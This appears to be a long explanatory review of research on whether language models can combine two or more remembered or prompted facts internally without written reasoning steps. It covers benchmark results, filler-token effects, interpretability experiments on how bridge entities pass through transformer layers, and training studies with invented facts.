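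The clearest evidence that a model can learn to combine facts from ordinary training text comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose training text is public. Yang and colleagues could therefore check exactly what text it had been trained on, and when. They found 110 two-hop questions for which OLMo could recall both facts at some point in training, had never been trained on text containing the first entity with the answer, and didn't seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, including one about the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. In 12 of the 13, it began to answer correctly only after it had learned both single facts. Thirteen is a small number, but this order is what we would expect if the model was combining the facts.

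### Teaching a model two invented facts

Researchers who test models on invented facts don't need to search the training data for shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains of facts, such as one that links Russ to his spouse, Hay, and Hay to a birthplace, Showing. They then gave Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o extra training on these chains.

For 450 of the chains, the models trained on the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. This was meant to encourage the models to learn a general way of combining facts. For the other 243 chains, the models trained only on the single facts, each in 30 different wordings, and were tested on the two-hop questions.

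The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four did no better than chance. The researchers also checked how much probability Llama and Qwen gave to the right city, since a model might give the right answer more probability without choosing it. Both gave the right city about as much probability as a city taken at random from the other answers.

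Balesni and colleagues then tried two fixes, the first of which changed where the model stores the facts. These models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed series of layers. If the layers that hold Hay's birthplace come before those that hold Russ's marriage, the network retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were scattered at random, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy would be around 50%, not zero. The researchers still forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into its early layers and the second facts into later ones, but accuracy stayed at chance.

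The second repair rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity partway through its layers. It learned to do so for the chains in its training set, but not for others.

Llama did score above zero in two easier set-ups, one with both facts in the prompt and one with both facts in the same training document. The second result is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model trained on a document that mentions both Russ and Showing can link them directly, without going through Hay.

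### One invented fact and one real one

The last experiment by Balesni and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, for example that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked when her favourite language was released, or who created it. The model had to supply the second fact from its original training. Across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps.

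The 20% figure includes questions where the model didn't know the second fact. If all its correct answers came from the 65% of questions where it did know that fact, it combined the facts in about 31% of them, which still leaves a compositionality gap of roughly 70%.

No training document linked Nadia to the creator of Scala, so a memorised answer can't explain the result. Surnames may hint at the answer in a few of the 17 sets, since "Virtanen" is a common Finnish surname and one set concerns countries of birth, but a surname doesn't help with programming languages. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can combine two separately learned facts in its internal states. It doesn't show that models do this reliably or that larger models do it better, since it tested only the 8B model.

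This changed the paper's conclusion. In the first version, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) called the failure a "two-hop curse" and stressed that models "completely fail" on facts learned separately. Readers of that version could have concluded that models must write out their reasoning whenever they combine facts.

It remains unclear why one real fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent an entity differently when it is the answer to a lookup than when it is the starting point. Llama learned "Hay" from only two separate facts, once as the answer to a question about Russ and once as the start of a question about birthplaces, and the two representations may not match. Scala appears in both roles in many real documents, so the model may have developed a single representation for both. This explanation would fit the results, but the researchers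 did not test it. They also did not test whether a model could go from a real fact to an invented one, since they used the invented fact only as the first hop.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to control all of their training and test the effect of exposure. The models were trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with details such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. Models trained only on single facts learned about 97% of them but answered roughly 1% of two-hop questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Models with 124 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly.

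Next they added two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text, trying nine formats. For people who appeared in these statements, accuracy on two-hop questions rose as high as 76%. For everyone else, it stayed at 1% to 2% in every format. Statements that left out the friend's name raised accuracy, but statements that included it did not do so on their own.

The 76% may come from memorising answers rather than combining facts, so it may not support the idea that models do well with countries because they have seen country facts in combination. If the training text gives the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend, the model can memorise it as a fact about Zinedine. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people and not a reusable method. Three-hop accuracy also stayed at 1% to 2%, as expected if the models had memorised the two-hop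 answers.

They describe exposure to combined facts as a necessary condition, which seems to conflict with the result about Nadia, who never appeared in a combined fact. Both can be true if the bridge needs the exposure and the first person doesn't. Scala, the bridge, had plenty of exposure before Nadia was introduced. In the GPT-2 experiment, friends and enemies always came from the same group, so a person with no exposure always had a friend with none. A fairer comparison would give an unexposed person an exposed friend.

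### Chaining facts through numbers

A test from January 2026 returns to real facts, but joins unrelated ones through a number so that a model is unlikely to have memorised the link. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires knowing that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, two facts that hardly any text would connect.

Each question starts with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an atomic number, an age at death or a state's seats in Congress. A template then uses the number to identify an element, the US state that joined the Union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus that number. Further templates lead from the state to its motto, flower or number of counties, and from the award winner to a birthday or year of birth. Every template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one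 would score below 5%, and the same is true of the intermediate steps. The templates also avoid phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

Models had to answer at once. The scores below are for each model's most favourable set-up.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

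On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. These scores don't separate failures to combine facts from failures to recall them. Recall failures hardly matter for recent models, judging by Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single steps right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. GPT-4 may have lacked more of the facts, in which case its low score would understate its ability to combine them.

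Up to three hops, Gemini's accuracy falls roughly as it would if the model carried a result into the next hop successfully 60% of the time. Three hops require it to do this twice, which would give 36% accuracy, close to the 34% observed. Four hops would give about 22%, but Gemini did much worse, so something beyond a fixed risk per hop must limit longer chains. Detkov and colleagues found a similar drop in other recent models, which scored between 37% and 64% at two hops but at most 12% at four or more, although they knew every fact.

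A related test suggests that models have difficulty when one lookup depends on another, rather than when they recall several facts at once. Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89% when asked for the sum of two remembered numbers, such as an age at death and an atomic number. A model can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them. When the models were asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, accuracy fell to 7% for Opus 4.5 and 36% for Gemini, even though the additional fact is easy.

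Opus 4.5 also did much better when it didn't need to remember anything. In another version of the test, the prompt included a table for each hop, such as a list of the physics prizewinners for every year. With the question and tables repeated, the model answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It can therefore follow a chain of four steps internally. But following tables only requires matching strings, which is easier than recalling facts, so we can't tell from this result how much of the difficulty comes from recall alone and how much from having to recall a fact about something the model has only just worked out.

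### Filler tokens and the Gemini caveat

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini include a boost from filler tokens. These are text with no useful content, here the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. They give the network more positions at which to compute, but the text contains no intermediate results because it is the same for every question.

| Model | Two hops, without filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, without filler | Three hops, with filler |
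|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler tokens. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a smaller gain in mathematics, where filler raised Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%, and notes that earlier work had found no benefit for models released before 2024. A test of what a model can do without written steps may therefore underestimate the model unless it also includes filler.

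Gemini 3 Pro's scores may be too high or too low because users can't switch off its written reasoning. The test therefore supplied the beginning of each answer and marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. But the test reached the model through an intermediary service, which might have failed to pass on some of the reasoning, making the scores too high. This seems unlikely to have happened often, because Gemini stayed near chance on four-hop questions, which written reasoning would have made easy, and the test limited its output to 20 tokens. The unusual set-up could also have lowered the scores.

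The choice of facts also affects the scores. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. A difference of a few points between two models on a test like this is weak evidence that one is better.

### GPT-6 Astra

Models have improved a great deal since January. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on a wide range of tasks without written steps. The best, GPT-5.5, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about three minutes. The task length at which the best models succeed half the time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that this length was probably 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The estimate is rough because Astra scored 98% or more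 on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. To get a usable figure, the researchers had to add ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assume that Astra would fail them all.

On one of the benchmarks, a lookup task with up to ten hops, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The task seems to supply the links in the prompt, so it tests whether a model can follow a chain but not whether it can recall the facts.

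A small set of newly written questions does test recall. In one, the model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name (Nikola Tesla), count the letters in "Tesla" (five) and name the element with that atomic number (boron). Other versions describe Belgrade indirectly, each adding a step to the previous one. Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol answered each version 20 or 50 times.

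| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning for any of the answers. The percentages can't be compared with the averages from January because these are variants of a single question, picked because they were instructive. Still, Astra could combine chains of remembered facts on which Sol almost always failed, though Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew.

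The cause of the improvement is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers more than once. This could let the network look up a fact on a later pass, after it has worked out the bridge. But Raschka points out that making a model larger also adds computation before each word, so looping may not explain the improvement.

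## How the network passes from one hop to the next

An ordinary transformer makes one pass through its layers for each word it produces. To answer a two-hop question immediately, it has to find and use the bridge entity within that pass. Researchers have traced parts of this process in smaller models by reading and altering their internal states.

### One pass through the layers

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. Each layer updates these states in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's state separately. If $h_i^l$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, then

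$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^l + F_i^l,$$

where $A$ is what attention adds and $F$ is what the MLP adds. The last token's state after the final layer determines the next word.

Information can move only forwards through the text and upwards through the layers. The state at one word can't depend on the words after it, and a result computed in layer 20 is available to layer 21 but not to layer 10. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and the 70B version has 80. However, each word a model writes becomes input to the first layer, so a model that has written "Spielberg" can use all its layers to look up his birth year.

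Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They describe three stages:

1. In the early layers, the state at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information about Lennon to the last word, "is".
3. In later layers, the state at "is" comes to represent Yoko Ono.

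The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to read a state. They copied the state into a second prompt, where it replaced a placeholder at the end of a list of names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East"). The model then continued the text. If it wrote about John Lennon, the state probably represented him.

When Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge first became readable, on average, around layer 8 and the answer around layer 17. In Llama 3 70B the averages were closer, at layers 27 and 31. Across six models, Patchscopes found the bridge at the expected word in only 46% to 75% of correct answers. In the other cases, the method may have missed it, or the model may have reached the answer some other way. Biran and colleagues had removed the most obvious shortcuts by dropping any question that a model still answered correctly without the song's name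 or without the words "the performer of".

### A bridge that arrives too late

A network learns about Lennon's marriage largely from text that names Lennon. In such text the name is part of the input, so the lower layers can look up the marriage. In the two-hop prompt, the network identifies Lennon only partway through its layers, after the lower ones have run. The upper layers can then complete the answer only if they also store the fact about his marriage.

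Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which gives the network another chance to use its lower layers. They recorded a state from a later layer, then ran the same prompt again and inserted that state at the same word in an earlier layer. The table shows how often back-patching could correct a wrong answer and the average layer at which the bridge first became readable. All the wrong answers come from questions where the model knew both facts.

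| Model | Layers | Bridge readable, right answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | Repaired by a patch at "Imagine" | Repaired by a patch at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
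| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The repairs support the idea that the model had the knowledge but couldn't reach it in time. The percentages are generous, though, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. Nobody could know in advance which pair to use, and the researchers themselves say back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions.

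The timing is weaker evidence. When the answer was wrong, the bridge appeared later in four of the six models and slightly earlier in the other two. The delay reached three layers only in Llama 3 8B. Late arrival also can't be the only obstacle, because when Balesni and colleagues trained invented facts into Llama's layers in the right order, the model still did no better than chance.

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) found a different problem in prompts like "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the model's errors usually came from stopping one hop early. The paper compared how Llama 2 7B ranked the right answer (Leopold), the bridge (Maria, Mozart's mother) and the person reached by skipping a hop (Constanze, Mozart's own wife). In 568 questions about people, the right answer came first 52.3% of the time, the bridge 42.4% and the skipped hop 5.3%.

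Word order helps explain this. The network processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, so its state at "mother" is the same as in the prompt "Mozart's mother is", where the next word should be "Maria". By the upper layers, that state already makes "Maria" the likely next word. In the wrong answers, attention picked up this information around layer 28, with only a few layers left to apply "spouse". Those layers made "Leopold" more likely, but they made "Maria" even more likely.

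Yu and colleagues therefore added connections, called back attention, that let lower layers read the higher-layer states of other words. On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer with these connections matched an ordinary two-layer one. They also report that giving four existing language models back attention raised accuracy on five reasoning datasets. Unlike back-patching, this method doesn't require picking the right layers for each question.

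### Does the answer depend on the bridge?

A readable bridge may still play no part in producing the answer. Yang and colleagues, in their early study of latent reasoning, tested the two hops separately with prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They measured how strongly the network recalls him as

$$\text{recall}(x) = \log \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x)\,W_U\big)_b .$$

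Here $x$ is the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a state into scores for possible next tokens, LayerNorm rescales the state first, and $b$ is the first token of the bridge's name. For the first hop, they checked whether recall of Stevie Wonder was higher for this song than for another, such as "Thriller". For the second, they moved the state slightly in the direction that increases recall,

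$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha \nabla_x\, \text{recall}(x),$$

and checked whether the model's output became more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance would give 50% on either check. These are the results at the best layer.

| Llama 2 model | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 64% |
| 13B | 72% | 65% |
| 70B | 78% | 61% |

The larger model was better at recalling the bridge but no better at using it. This could explain why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not shrink as models grew. The two checks' results are averages over kinds of question that differed widely. Both were strongly positive for questions that ask for a country's national anthem and identify the country by its president, for instance, but some other kinds showed little sign of either hop. The test may underestimate the second hop because it changes the state in only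 one layer at a time.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic provide the clearest causal evidence, though for very few prompts. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built a replacement model that approximates Haiku using MLPs with 30 million "features", units that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. This let them trace which features influenced which others.

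In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital, and both sets of features together favour "Austin". The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. Haiku named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and it stopped naming capitals when they suppressed the features for "capital".

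Then they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for another place, leaving the prompt unchanged.

| Features activated in place of Texas | Haiku's most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original run) | Austin | 98% |
| California | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% |

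A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't produce these answers, and probably little training text links Dallas to Constantinople. Haiku must be able to take a representation of a place and find its capital, even when the city in the prompt isn't in that place.

For the three places outside the United States, the researchers had to activate the new features about four times as strongly. The later steps may therefore be partly specialised for US states. The example was also easy, and the researchers picked it because the method worked. They say their diagrams give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment shows that a commercial model can use a real intermediate step, but it does not show how often models do so.

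### Answers that appear before their bridges

The account so far suggests that the network solves hops in layer order, with each bridge appearing in an earlier layer than the next. *Layer-Order Inversion*, from January 2026, disputes this for longer chains. It applies Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

On four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at the last word around layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the starting entity, around layer 5.6. If the network needed that bridge to work out the answer, the bridge should have become readable first. On two-hop questions it did, at layer 4.6, compared with 10.1 for the answer. The four-hop result therefore doesn't contradict Biran and colleagues, who studied only two-hop questions.

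The paper proposes that MLPs in the lower layers recall many things associated with the words so far, which may include the final answer, and that attention in the upper layers then extracts the one that fits the question. On this view, a model that has stored every fact it needs can still fail, either because the longer question doesn't trigger recall of the later facts or because the upper layers don't favour the right answer strongly enough over the bridges.

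There are two reasons to be cautious about the inversion. First, the averages for GPT-J don't show it. On four-hop questions, its first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 and its answer at 9.5, although it answered only 42 of these questions correctly. Second, a model may be able to guess some answers from the wording of the question. If a question asks for an official language, for example, "English" could become readable very early without any reasoning. The paper keeps questions where the model got the single facts and the combined answer right, which doesn't exclude guesses.

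The early answer may also have little effect on the model's output. To test this, the researchers disrupted the states at different words and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting the lower layers at the last few words lowered it more than disrupting them at the starting entity, so the early answer seems to matter there. In Llama 3 8B, which showed the clearest inversion, the starting entity mattered much more, so that model relied less on the early answer. These results fit a network that produces an early answer and also works through the chain.

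### How much practice each extra hop needs

Researchers can train small models from scratch to see when layer-by-layer lookup develops. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, invented 500 people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They trained a small GPT-2 model on every individual fact and some of the multi-hop questions, then tested it on the remaining questions. The table shows the smallest number of training questions they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy.

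| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Needed when easier questions came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40,000 | 20,000 | not applicable |
| Three | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Four | 16 million | 2 million | 100,000 |

The thresholds are rough because the amounts of training data tested were far apart. The model scored 6% after training on one million four-hop questions and 100% after training on two million. Memorising the questions can't explain the perfect score, since the test questions were new and the model had trained on only an eighth of the possible ones.

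The amount of training data needed seems to depend more on the number of possible combinations than on the number of steps. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. Teaching two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop, also helped a great deal, but mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less. The last column of the table leaves out the easier questions, which added to the total amount of training.

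Inside the trained four-hop model, the hops did follow layer order. Changing the first bridge affected the answer mostly in the first layer, changing the second mostly in the second and third layers, and changing later bridges in higher layers. A network can therefore learn to solve a long chain in order with enough training on such questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* studied models trained on ordinary text, which probably contained far fewer four-hop questions.

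If each hop uses up some layers, longer chains should need deeper networks. Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of layers $L$ for $k$ hops,

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH},$$

where $p$ is the number of bits in each stored number, $d$ is the length of a hidden state and $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof treats the network as a message between two parties, one holding the relations and the other the starting entity. The message must be long enough to describe what the whole chain of relations does to any starting entity. The proof assumes that where attention looks doesn't depend on that entity, and it covers the worst case over possible sets of relations.

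The bound barely constrains real models. For a small GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, $d = 768$ and $H = 12$, so the denominator is about 1.2 million, and four hops would need at least 0.000003 layers. The bound does show that the required depth eventually grows in proportion to $k$ if everything else stays fixed. The evidence that a four-hop chain takes several layers comes from the experiments.

### Facts that the upper layers can't use

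Yao and colleagues' training questions covered each second-hop fact about ten times on average. In an August 2026 experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed what happens when training never combines a fact with another. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 single facts, 5% of which never appeared in a two-hop example.

The model learned to answer new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in other combinations. With longer training, it also improved on questions where only the second fact had appeared in other combinations. But when the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training lasted, even though the model knew that fact and could find the bridge entity.

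The explanation resembles the one for late bridges, but here the problem is what the upper layers learned to do. When the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only turn it into an output word. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive a bridge and must look up a fact about it, which they learn to do only for facts that appeared in the second position during training. Zhang and colleagues checked this by training the upper layers further on the facts missing from that position, presented as hidden states instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions.

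This could also explain why Llama succeeded with Scala as the bridge while Karmim and colleagues' models failed with invented friends. Ordinary text about programming has probably given Llama practice at looking up facts about Scala from indirect descriptions.

A looped network, a design GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, is a more general remedy. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the second run of this block can look up a fact about the bridge as the first run would if the prompt named it. This works like back-patching, except that it happens on every question and the network trains with it.

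| Looped model and data | Both facts seen in combinations | Only the second | Only the first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata facts in sentences | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata facts in sentences | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The last two columns show the gain, because the standard model scored near chance on both kinds of question. The results for real facts are lower but still far better than failure. All these models were small, and the researchers repeated the block only once, so we can't tell from this experiment how many hops a large looped model could handle.

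Ordinary web text may provide little practice at combining facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them on one trillion tokens. In one test, the prompt lists three people's birth years and matches each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33%.

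The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and every other design and size scored within five points of guessing. With 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements, even those transformers lost most of their advantage. Yet every model tested on a one-hop version without the unrelated text scored at least 99%.

The models in this test failed to follow the link, even though the facts were in the prompt and they didn't have to recall anything from their weights. A training run of this size costs about $100,000, which is small by commercial standards, and Allen-Zhu tested the models before any of the later training that companies add. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a ten-hop lookup task shows that the weakness isn't permanent. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in training, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that models need less training to learn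 longer chains when they learn shorter ones first.

### The reversal curse

A network may also be able to use a fact in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues (2024) called this the reversal curse, and found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". In their tests, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but often couldn't name her son.

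This is unsurprising given how the network is trained. From the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it learns to produce the mother's name after reading the son's. Nothing in that sentence trains it to produce "Tom Cruise" after reading "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The network seems to store the fact in only one direction, whereas a database can look up a triple from either end.

A model that knows a fact in one direction may still fail a multi-hop question that needs it in the other. "In what year was Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son born?" should be harder than its two facts suggest, because the first hop goes from mother to son, the reverse of the usual direction. A careful test would count a failure to name the son as a missing fact, while a test that asked only for Tom Cruise's mother would wrongly count it as a failure to combine the two facts.

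The reversal curse applies to facts stored in the weights. If a sentence stating a fact is in the prompt, the model can usually read it in either direction. Writing out steps can also help if the model can think of likely answers and check each one in the forward direction. Training on text that states the fact both ways removes the problem for that fact.

Newer models may do better on famous families because they have seen more text that mentions the child after the parent, so their scores on such questions can't show whether the reversal curse is gone. A fair test would use invented or very obscure facts that the training text states in only one direction. Models trained to predict the next word probably still have the problem with such facts, but this is an inference from the training method, not a measurement of late 2026 models.

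### Two routes in one network

The Dallas experiment shows that models don't always just repeat memorised answers. But the same diagram contains a direct link from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut to answer a single prompt. A model can therefore reason and match patterns at the same time.

The balance can differ between questions and models. Yang and colleagues found strong signs of both hops in up to 23% of their 52 question types, and much weaker signs in many others. The early guesses described in *Layer-Order Inversion* had more effect in GPT-J than in the stronger Llama 3 8B.

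Finding an intermediate step inside the network also doesn't rule out pattern matching. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching by a kind of substitution, and Zhang and colleagues' standard model does something very similar internally. When two descriptions refer to the same bridge entity, the states they produce become interchangeable, and the model can then answer new questions. But it can't treat a description as interchangeable with the entity's name, so when given a description, it can't use what it learned only under the name.

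Looped training largely removes that limit. The state for the bridge becomes much more like the state for its name, and the model can apply facts it has never seen in a combination. This is closer to what people usually mean by reasoning, since the step works for whatever the model knows about the entity. Llama's success with Nadia and Scala doesn't show which of these abilities it has. To find out, researchers would need a second fact the model knows well but has never had to look up from a description.

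## Following a chain through facts in the prompt, with and without written steps

A model can follow longer chains without writing out steps when the prompt states every fact, because it doesn't have to recall any of them. In October 2026, Detkov and colleagues measured the difference by having open models follow the same kind of chain from memory and from the prompt, with written reasoning switched off. The chains had one to six hops and used 30 Wikidata relations, such as director, founder and birth year. The researchers dropped any chain with a direct Wikidata link between entities more than one hop apart, since a model could use that link to skip a hop.

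In the prompt test, the entities had invented names, and the prompt also contained 16 decoy chains with the same relations. The decoys included birth years too, so a model had to start from the right name to find the correct one.

When the facts were in the prompt, three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. From memory, the same models answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, although they knew every fact. This fits the January test in which Claude Opus 4.5 followed most four-step chains through tables in its prompt. But accuracy still fell on longer chains. Kimi did best, with 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six, where the other two models did no better than chance.

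Models need a lot of training to follow even two hops. Allen-Zhu's models could barely answer questions about birth years given in the prompt, and they did no better with other wordings or other kinds of facts.

In a third condition, the prompt stated the facts under their real names, among real decoys. Accuracy at six hops was 36% to 71%, compared with 4% to 29% for invented names and 2% to 6% for memory alone. One possible reason is that models recall some of the hops from memory and have fewer to follow in the text. But real names also let models guess. A chain that passes through Kyoto probably ends somewhere in Japan, and the check for direct links doesn't remove such guesses.

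### Why a random graph is harder

The same models did far worse on a task that looks simpler. Detkov and colleagues gave them a network of 50 to 60 nodes with random two-letter names, written as a list of links such as AB-CD. The three models were right 99% to 100% of the time when asked for a node directly linked to AB, 9% to 40% of the time when asked for one exactly two hops away, and 12% to 24% of the time at three hops.

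These scores are worse than they look, because a random guess has a fair chance of being right. Each node has about three links, so roughly eight nodes are exactly two hops away and roughly 14 are exactly three. Naming a node at random would succeed about 14% of the time at two hops and 25% at three. At least one model scored below chance at two hops, and none scored above chance at three.

Detkov and colleagues don't explain why the two tasks differ so much, but the questions differ in ways that may explain this. A Wikidata question names the relation for every hop, so only one fact fits at each step. The graph question specifies only "two hops", and the links have no labels. If AB has three neighbours and each of those has several more, a model that answers without written steps must either follow one neighbour or carry several through its layers in parallel.

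The word "exactly" requires a further check. Going from AB to CD and back to AB takes two steps, but AB is not two hops from itself. A node reached in two steps may also be a direct neighbour of AB, which makes it a wrong answer. The model has to rule out such nodes after finding a candidate, whereas at the end of a Wikidata chain it can answer without this check.

The format probably hurts too. The links have no direction and each appears once, so to find the neighbours of CD, a model has to match CD on either side of a dash. Information in a transformer moves only forwards through the text, so a model processing CD-YE can store the link at YE but not at CD.

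The random graph tests searching and bookkeeping as well as chaining, so its scores are a poor estimate of how many hops a model can follow. Models that could nearly always name a neighbour counted a node's neighbours correctly only 43% to 69% of the time. At two or more hops, they got at most 16% of the counts right and listed the full set of nodes at most 12% of the time.

### Guessing among distractors

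Older models could have trouble following a two-hop chain when the prompt contained even one other chain. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B on short arguments with invented names. In one pattern, one sentence places a species in a genus, another places the genus in a family, and the model has to name the species' family. Adding one distractor chain of the same kind halved the probability of the right answer. With more distractors, the model assigned the right family about the same probability as each of the wrong ones.

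Llama 2 apparently limited its answers to the ends of chains and chose among them at random. To see how a network could do this, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts containing five chains of meaningless symbols. For the first few hundred training steps, it guessed among the five ends. It could tell an end from a bridge because a bridge appears twice, as the result of one fact and the start of another. Its accuracy rose sharply around step 800 and then became almost perfect.

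By then the network had learned to take one hop per layer. In the species example, it would work like this:

1. In the first layer, each result copies the item it came from. The genus now carries a note of its species, and the family carries a note of its genus.
2. In the second layer, the species name at the end of the prompt looks for an item whose note matches it, and finds the genus.
3. In the third layer, it looks for an item whose note matches the genus, and finds the family.

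This method needs $k+1$ layers for $k$ hops. With a more efficient method, the number of layers would grow only logarithmically with $k$, but the network didn't learn one.

Llama 2's training seems to have ended just before the jump in performance. After Guo and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 prompts, each with one distractor chain, it gave the right answer a high probability even with four distractor chains. They used only a handful of sentence patterns, so the improvement may not extend to other wording. Still, the model learned the task so quickly that its original failure seems to come from too little training on such problems. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B already favoured the right answer when there were several distractors, and the models Detkov and colleagues tested made no mistakes on two-hop questions with 16 decoys.

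### One hard pass or several easy ones

A model with dozens of layers would have room for far more than six hops if each hop took one layer. Kimi's decline suggests that ordinary training doesn't teach a network to use its layers this way.

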